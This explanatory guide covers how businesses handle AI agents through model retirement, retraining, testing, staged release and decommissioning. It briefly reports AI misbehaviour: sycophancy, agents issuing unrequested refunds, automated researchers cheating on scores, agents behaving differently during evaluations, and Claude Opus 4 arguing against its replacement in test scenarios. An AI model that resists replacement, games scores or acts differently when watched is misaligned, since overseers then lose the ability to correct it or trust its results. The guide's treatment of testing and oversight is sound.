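People often like flattery, so a trial that measures whether users are pleased can favour a flattering model. Similarly, the retailer's customers will probably give excellent ratings to an agent that gives them refunds they didn't ask for, so a trial judged by customer satisfaction could select the version that gives away the most money.

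### When the provider retires the model

A known-good version of an agent works only while its model is available. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so 61 days later, on 30 November. Requests to the model on Anthropic's service now return an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, so the old model may still be available there for a while.

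An intermediary can also withdraw a model before its developer does. GitHub (2026) scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for removal from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired the model.

The change in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* that matters most to the retailer is that developers can no longer force the model to call a particular tool. With Sonnet 4.5, a developer could, for example, require the agent to call a tool that checks the refund rules before it answered. Sonnet 5.5 rejects a request that does this. Anthropic's alternative is to describe in the prompt when to use the tool, but the model can then answer without calling it. The retailer should therefore set its payment system to block any refund without a completed check.

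Changes that produce no error are harder to notice. Sonnet 5.5 returns the longer notes it writes between tool calls in a part of the response that is empty by default. If the retailer copied those notes into its action record, the entries could go blank without warning.

The same text also produces about 30% more tokens, the fragments of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's work. A reply of 900 tokens would become about 1,170, so a limit of 1,000 could cut it off. The new model also reasons before answering unless told otherwise, and that reasoning counts towards the limit.

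Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. OpenAI can also shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. A business that needs months to test a change shouldn't build an important agent on a preview model.

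Before the deadline, the retailer should run the same messages through both models and compare what the agents do, including every refund they attempt, because it can't go back to the old model afterwards. If the new model attempts the refunds again, the withdrawn permission will still block them, however the model responds to its prompt.

### Training a behaviour out

When a behaviour comes from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, someone can train the model further to discourage it. The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, who had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten unwanted behaviours:

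| Failure | What the model does | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows is false | Gemma-2-2B |
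| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

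For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw its scores on three to five tests before trying again. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

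(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that work on every test because it is zero if any share is zero. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on three tests score 0.5, while 0.9, 0.6 and 0 score 0, although the ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, the retrained models did better on almost every failure. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A retailer that wants to train away refunds nobody requested would therefore have to write several different tests itself.

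Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favoured the automated researchers, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans submitted one idea each time and couldn't revise it. Closing 85% of the gap can still leave many failures, since a model that originally failed 40% of the tests would still fail 6%.

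The training can also damage other abilities. Chen and colleagues checked only general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified a method only when the decline was statistically clear. They also note that fixing one failure can worsen another, so when they had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, they scored all ten failures together. The retrained model reached 65% on their alignment measure, against 72% for the released model.

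About 2.4% of the automated attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, that automated research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects and leave people wrongly confident. This is less likely where good tests already exist. Chen and colleagues seem to accept the distinction, since they dropped "reliably" from their paper's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

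In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also used an agent to retrain models, and reported lower rates of sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Neither project involved a commercial agent with access to money.

There is much less evidence on whether a behaviour stays away. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The GPT-4o update is a reason for doubt. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main training signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". One of them was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sycophancy had only been suppressed, and it came back when the developers were working on something else. Anyone who trains a behaviour out should therefore test for it again after every later round of training.

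Most businesses can't retrain the model they rent. OpenAI has closed its self-service training to new customers and will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have trained will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model, after which customers have to start again. Removing a permission is a cheaper and more certain way than retraining to stop a single unwanted action, such as a refund. Training makes more sense for behaviours that no permission controls, such as flattery.

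### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer tests the changed agent on 300 messages and sees no unasked refund. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 300 clean trials therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 unrequested refunds a day at 10,000 messages a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

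The upper bound after *n* clean trials is approximately 3/*n*. To show that the agent issues no more than one unasked refund a day, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean trials. One failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Testing the messages most likely to trigger the behaviour reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the agent issues unasked refunds only when a customer asks about a late parcel, and 2% of messages are about late parcels. A random sample of 300 messages would include about six of these. If the retailer instead tests 300 messages about late parcels and sees no unasked refunds, the 1% bound applies to the 200 such messages it receives each day, which means at most about two unasked refunds a day. This holds only if the agent never issues them in reply to other messages, so the retailer should test a sample of those too.

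The calculation fails if the trials aren't independent. If the retailer runs ten messages 30 times each, it learns mostly how the agent handles those ten. The messages should also look real, and the agent should have its usual tools and memory, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An agent that issues no refunds to "Test Customer 1" may still issue them to a real customer.

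Once the agent no longer has permission to issue refunds, the tests should count both its attempts to issue them and its promises of them. The payment system will block the attempts, but a false promise will still reach the customer.

### Releasing the changed agent in stages

The retailer can collect much of the remaining evidence from live work, provided that it limits the damage while it does so. A reasonable sequence would be:

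1. Run the changed agent on recorded messages with simulated tools.
2. Run it on live messages without letting it act or reply, and have staff compare its choices with what the current agent does.
3. Give it 1% of messages, or 100 a day, and have a person read every conversation.
4. Give it 10% for several days, with automatic counts and a sample for staff to read.
5. Give it everything, and keep the previous configuration ready for as long as its model is available.

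The early stages will reliably catch only common faults. Suppose the agent promises a refund the customer didn't ask for in one conversation in 1,000. Three days at the 1% stage, with 100 conversations a day, have about a 26% chance of revealing the fault. Three days at the 10% stage, with 1,000 a day, have about a 95% chance. A good result at the 1% stage is therefore not a reason to cut the 10% stage short.

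The retailer should choose customers for each stage at random and keep each customer on the same version, so that one version doesn't promise a refund the other has refused. Before the release begins, the retailer should write down which results will stop it. At the 1% stage, when staff can call the customer the same day, one false promise of a refund might be enough. The counts should include vouchers, refunds by other agents and transfers to staff, since the behaviour may have moved to one of these.

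After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the trial figures look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle changes. The retailer should likewise let an experienced support employee halt the release if the agent's replies seem wrong, even before anyone has measured the problem.

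## Closing the agent for good and checking that it is closed

Suppose the invoicing firm keeps its repaired support agent for a few more months and then replaces it with a better one. A planned stop ends the old agent's work and cancels its access. To close the agent for good, the firm also has to change the secrets the agent could read, decide which of its data to keep, and check over the following months that nothing still runs under the agent's name.

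### The closure sequence

Kovrr's *Decommissioning AI Agents* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI governance software, gives a sensible order: stop new work, finish what is under way, redirect later requests, revoke credentials, record the retirement and verify it. For the support agent, the full sequence would be:

1. Tell everyone who relies on the agent when it will close. *Agent Decommissioning*, a January 2026 playbook for financial firms, recommends two weeks' notice for agents that a manager can retire and at least 30 days for those that need a committee's approval.
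2. Hand unfinished work to a named person, including promises the agent made to customers, such as a call on Friday.
3. Redirect requests. Customers may reply to the agent's old emails for months, so its address should forward to staff.
4. Remove the triggers: scheduled jobs, webhooks and queue subscriptions.
5. Disable the agent's accounts, cancel its keys, and set the gateway to refuse and log any request that uses its identity.
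6. Change every shared secret the agent could read.
7. Archive what the firm has to keep and delete the rest.
8. Write the retirement record.
9. Watch for leftover activity, then delete the accounts.

The firm disables the accounts at first and deletes them only at the end, because deleting an account can also delete its files, free its name for reuse, and make later login attempts look like those of an unknown user. Kovrr recommends the gateway rule because outside platforms may be slow to apply a revocation. The log also shows whether anything is still trying to use the old identity.

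People often skip the sixth step. If the payment provider's key was on the agent's server, it will still work after the agent's own keys are cancelled, and a copy may survive in the agent's memory or logs. Replacing 60 secrets at ten minutes each would take ten hours, which is a good reason to limit what an agent can read from the start.

Some agents have no credentials of their own and act only within a user's session. Kovrr points out that removing the user's access then removes the agent's too. The firm still has to deal with the agent's memory and logs.

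Someone also has to start the closure. Kovrr notes that when a company cancels a project, the team moves on and the budget disappears while the agent's credentials keep working. If the agent's owner has left too, nobody may have the authority to approve its retirement. The company should name a second owner when it creates an agent, and review the agent whenever either owner changes jobs.

### The retirement record

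The retirement record, often called a tombstone, keeps anyone from reusing the agent's identity and lets auditors find its history. For the support agent, it might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Support agent, with its registry number and the name of every account it used |
| Status | Closing since 2 July; closed when the watch ends |
| Reason and approval | Replacement by a new agent; head of support |
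| Last version | Model, instructions and harness code, with their location in the archive |
| Credentials | Reference number of each key, the time of its cancellation and the result of a test login |
| Shared secrets | Payment provider's key; new key in use since 2 July |
| Triggers | Ticket webhook, Thursday survey and quarterly report, with the date of each removal |
| Unfinished work | Nine tickets, now with Priya Shah |
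| Effects still in place | One customer's invoices in another's mailbox; no confirmation of deletion |
| Data | What the firm kept, where, until when and why; what it deleted |
| Watch | Until 10 October; alerts go to the engineer on duty |

The record should never include the keys themselves. The sample record in Vaughan's *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement* (2026) contains only the date, reason, owner and an audit reference. It shows that someone decided to retire the agent, but an auditor couldn't use it to check whether the agent's access had ended.

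The registry should not allow a new agent to be registered under the old name. Otherwise, someone who finds the old configuration might recreate the agent, and any system that grants access by name would give it the old permissions. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, recommends also marking the identity as retired in access-control and monitoring systems, so that later calls fail and staff can see which agent made them.

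### What to keep and what to delete

The firm should keep the action record and other logs until a set date, because they show what the agent did. It should also keep the instructions, tool list and harness code, after removing any keys. It can delete cached documents and search indexes, which are mostly copies of material stored elsewhere. If the firm trained a model on customers' tickets, it should delete that model unless another agent uses it, because removing one customer's data from a trained model is very difficult.

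Several laws may affect how long a company keeps an agent's logs. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article mentions retirement, so a company shouldn't assume that closing an agent ends its duty to keep the logs.

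These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Under the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act covers a system already in service by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company that retires an applicant-ranking agent this year therefore has no duty under these articles to keep its logs, though employment law may still require it to.

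EU data protection law, by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a legitimate purpose. People can also ask for deletion, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The invoicing firm's support agent probably isn't high-risk, so the firm can't cite the AI Act as a reason to keep customers' messages. It could justify keeping the records of the faulty weekend for as long as customers might bring claims, but would struggle to justify keeping every conversation the agent ever had.

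A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, and it overrides the normal deletion date. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents it considers necessary. An engineer should ask the firm's lawyers about holds before deleting anything.

Suppose a company puts an applicant-ranking agent into service in January 2028 and closes it on 1 March 2029. It has to keep the last logs until at least 1 September. If a rejected applicant sues in April, the company should copy the records of every candidate for that vacancy to separate storage, since her case may depend on how the agent ranked the others. It can then delete the remaining logs on schedule.

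Financial firms often have to keep records for much longer. *Agent Decommissioning* recommends keeping conversation logs for seven to ten years for the most tightly controlled agents, and cites a six-year rule for American broker-dealers. A firm shouldn't apply the longest period to all its records, because it would then keep personal data that no rule requires it to keep.

Vaughan suggests replacing personal details in old logs with hashes, which are codes calculated from the original text. This reduces the risk from a leak but isn't deletion, because anyone who knows a customer's email address may be able to calculate the same hash and find that customer's entries.

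A firm with a retention policy may still be unable to find the logs. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mid-market companies often can't prove that their policy covers a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its records. Before closing the agent's account with a vendor, the firm should export the logs and try to retrieve one customer's entries from the archive.

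### Memory that contains personal data

An agent's memory is harder to sort because one note can contain both personal data and useful knowledge. Suppose the support agent saved the note "Ms Weber prefers German. Her bank rejects invoices without a reference number." The replacement agent could use the second fact without knowing whose bank it was. An employee can rewrite it as "this bank rejects invoices without a reference number", put it in a handover document and delete the original note. Ms Weber's language preference belongs in her customer account, where she can see and correct it.

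Reading 2,000 notes at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours. If that is too long, the firm can have staff search for notes on the subjects the replacement agent needs and delete the rest unread, as long as no legal hold applies. Removing names doesn't always hide a customer's identity. A note about "the dental practice that pays late" still identifies the customer if the firm serves only one dental practice.

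### Why an archive makes retirement reversible

If the firm keeps the agent's configuration, an engineer could probably restart the agent within a day, which is useful if the replacement fails in its first month. But the firm normally can't archive the model, because only the developer has its weights.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make old models available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* shows that a formal retirement may change little. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to developers on request.

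Anthropic made no such promise of access for other models, so the firm's archived agent might need a different model if it ever returned.

One of Anthropic's reasons is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no other option, showed what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it is less final. A more speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The announcement gives no evidence that preserving weights changes how models behave, but Anthropic describes the step as cheap.

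Preservation has risks too. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on computers where the developer can't switch it off, so the developer has to protect the weights for as long as it keeps them. An archived agent can also contain secrets. VentureBeat (2026) describes a criminal who offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The selling point was the executive's AI assistant, which had stored the company's production database and the keys to a trading account in unencrypted text files. Such files would be just as valuable in an archive, where a theft might go unnoticed for years.

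The firm should therefore remove keys from the archive, encrypt it, and require the same approval to restore the agent as to create a new one. *Agent Decommissioning* instead advises keeping the most tightly controlled agents in a disabled state for the whole retention period. Keeping a disabled agent is riskier than storing exported files because an administrator might be able to re-enable it, with its old permissions, in a few clicks.

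### Proof of closure

Before destroying her last copy of an old credential, an engineer should test it from another machine and read the error carefully. On most web services, a 401 error means the service rejected the credential, which is the right result. A 403 error often means the service recognised the credential but refused that particular request, so the credential may still work for other requests. If the request times out, she still doesn't know whether the credential works.

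The agent may also fail for a reason unrelated to its access. Anthropic returns a 404 error when a program requests a retired model. An old agent that receives this error appears to be shut down, but its key may still be valid, and someone could get the agent working again by changing the model name in its configuration. The engineer should test the key with a current model.

Firms may have to do these tests themselves. VentureBeat compared products that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks presented at a security conference in spring 2026. All four could find running agents, but none verified that a retired agent had no working credentials left. The products may have improved since, so a buyer should follow Kovrr's advice and ask the vendor to retire a live agent during the demonstration and prove that no credential still works.

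The firm can also check the agent's bill. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, so if the agent had its own key, the firm can confirm that that key's usage fell to zero. Charges can arrive late, so the firm should wait for a full billing period. Even then, a leftover script might be using the agent's helpdesk key without calling a model, and the bill would not show this.

The firm should also search its repositories, cloud accounts and laptops for copies of the agent. Searching for a distinctive sentence from its instructions or the reference number of one of its keys is more likely to find them than searching for its name, because someone who copied the agent may have renamed it.

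### How long to watch

During the watch, the gateway refuses and logs every call from the old identity. Seeing no calls is reassuring only if the alarm works, so on the first and last days an engineer should send a harmless request under the old identity and check that the gateway refuses it and alerts someone. If a real call arrives, the engineer should trace it, remove whatever made it and restart the watch.

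The firm has to keep watching a closed agent for longer than the longest gap between its scheduled runs. If a forgotten job runs every 91 days and the firm closes the agent at a random point in that cycle, the job has only a 33% chance (30/91) of running during a 30-day watch.

Vaughan recommends checks after 7, 30 and 90 days, but 90 days can be too short for a quarterly job. If the job runs on the first day of each quarter and the firm closes the agent on 2 July, the 90-day check falls on 30 September, one day before the next run. Monitoring for 100 days, until 10 October, covers that run and leaves time for retries.

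AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* warns that agents for tax season, quarterly reports and disaster recovery can look idle even though they are essential. An agent with a yearly job needs about 13 months of monitoring, which takes little effort because the gateway does it. A disaster-recovery agent has no schedule, so no fixed monitoring period can rule out a later call. The firm should run a recovery drill in a test environment and check whether anything tries to start the old agent.

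### What published procedures leave out

AWS's lifecycle guidance has a decommissioning runbook that removes resources, revokes permissions, updates the registry and notifies dependent systems automatically. It covers less of the closure sequence than Kovrr's guide:

| | AWS | Vaughan | Kovrr | *Agent Decommissioning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifies dependants | Yes | No | No | Yes, with notice periods |
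| Finishes open work | No | No | Yes | No |
| Changes secrets the agent could read | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sets retention periods for logs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checks after closure | No | Up to 90 days | Yes, for no stated period | No |

A firm could use Kovrr's sequence, add the notice and retention periods from *Agent Decommissioning*, and decide for itself how long the watch should last. None of the four procedures comes with evidence that companies following it leave fewer working credentials behind.

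Vaughan's order also needs changing, because he revokes credentials before blocking the agent's triggers. A scheduled job could then start the agent without the access it needs and leave a task half finished.

His sample script has a more serious fault. It ignores errors when it copies the agent's memory and transcripts to the archive, then clears the memory anyway, so if the copy fails, the only version could be lost. It also never creates the folder for the transcripts, so that copy will normally fail. The script then logs the agent as "DECOMMISSIONED", although it has not revoked any credentials.
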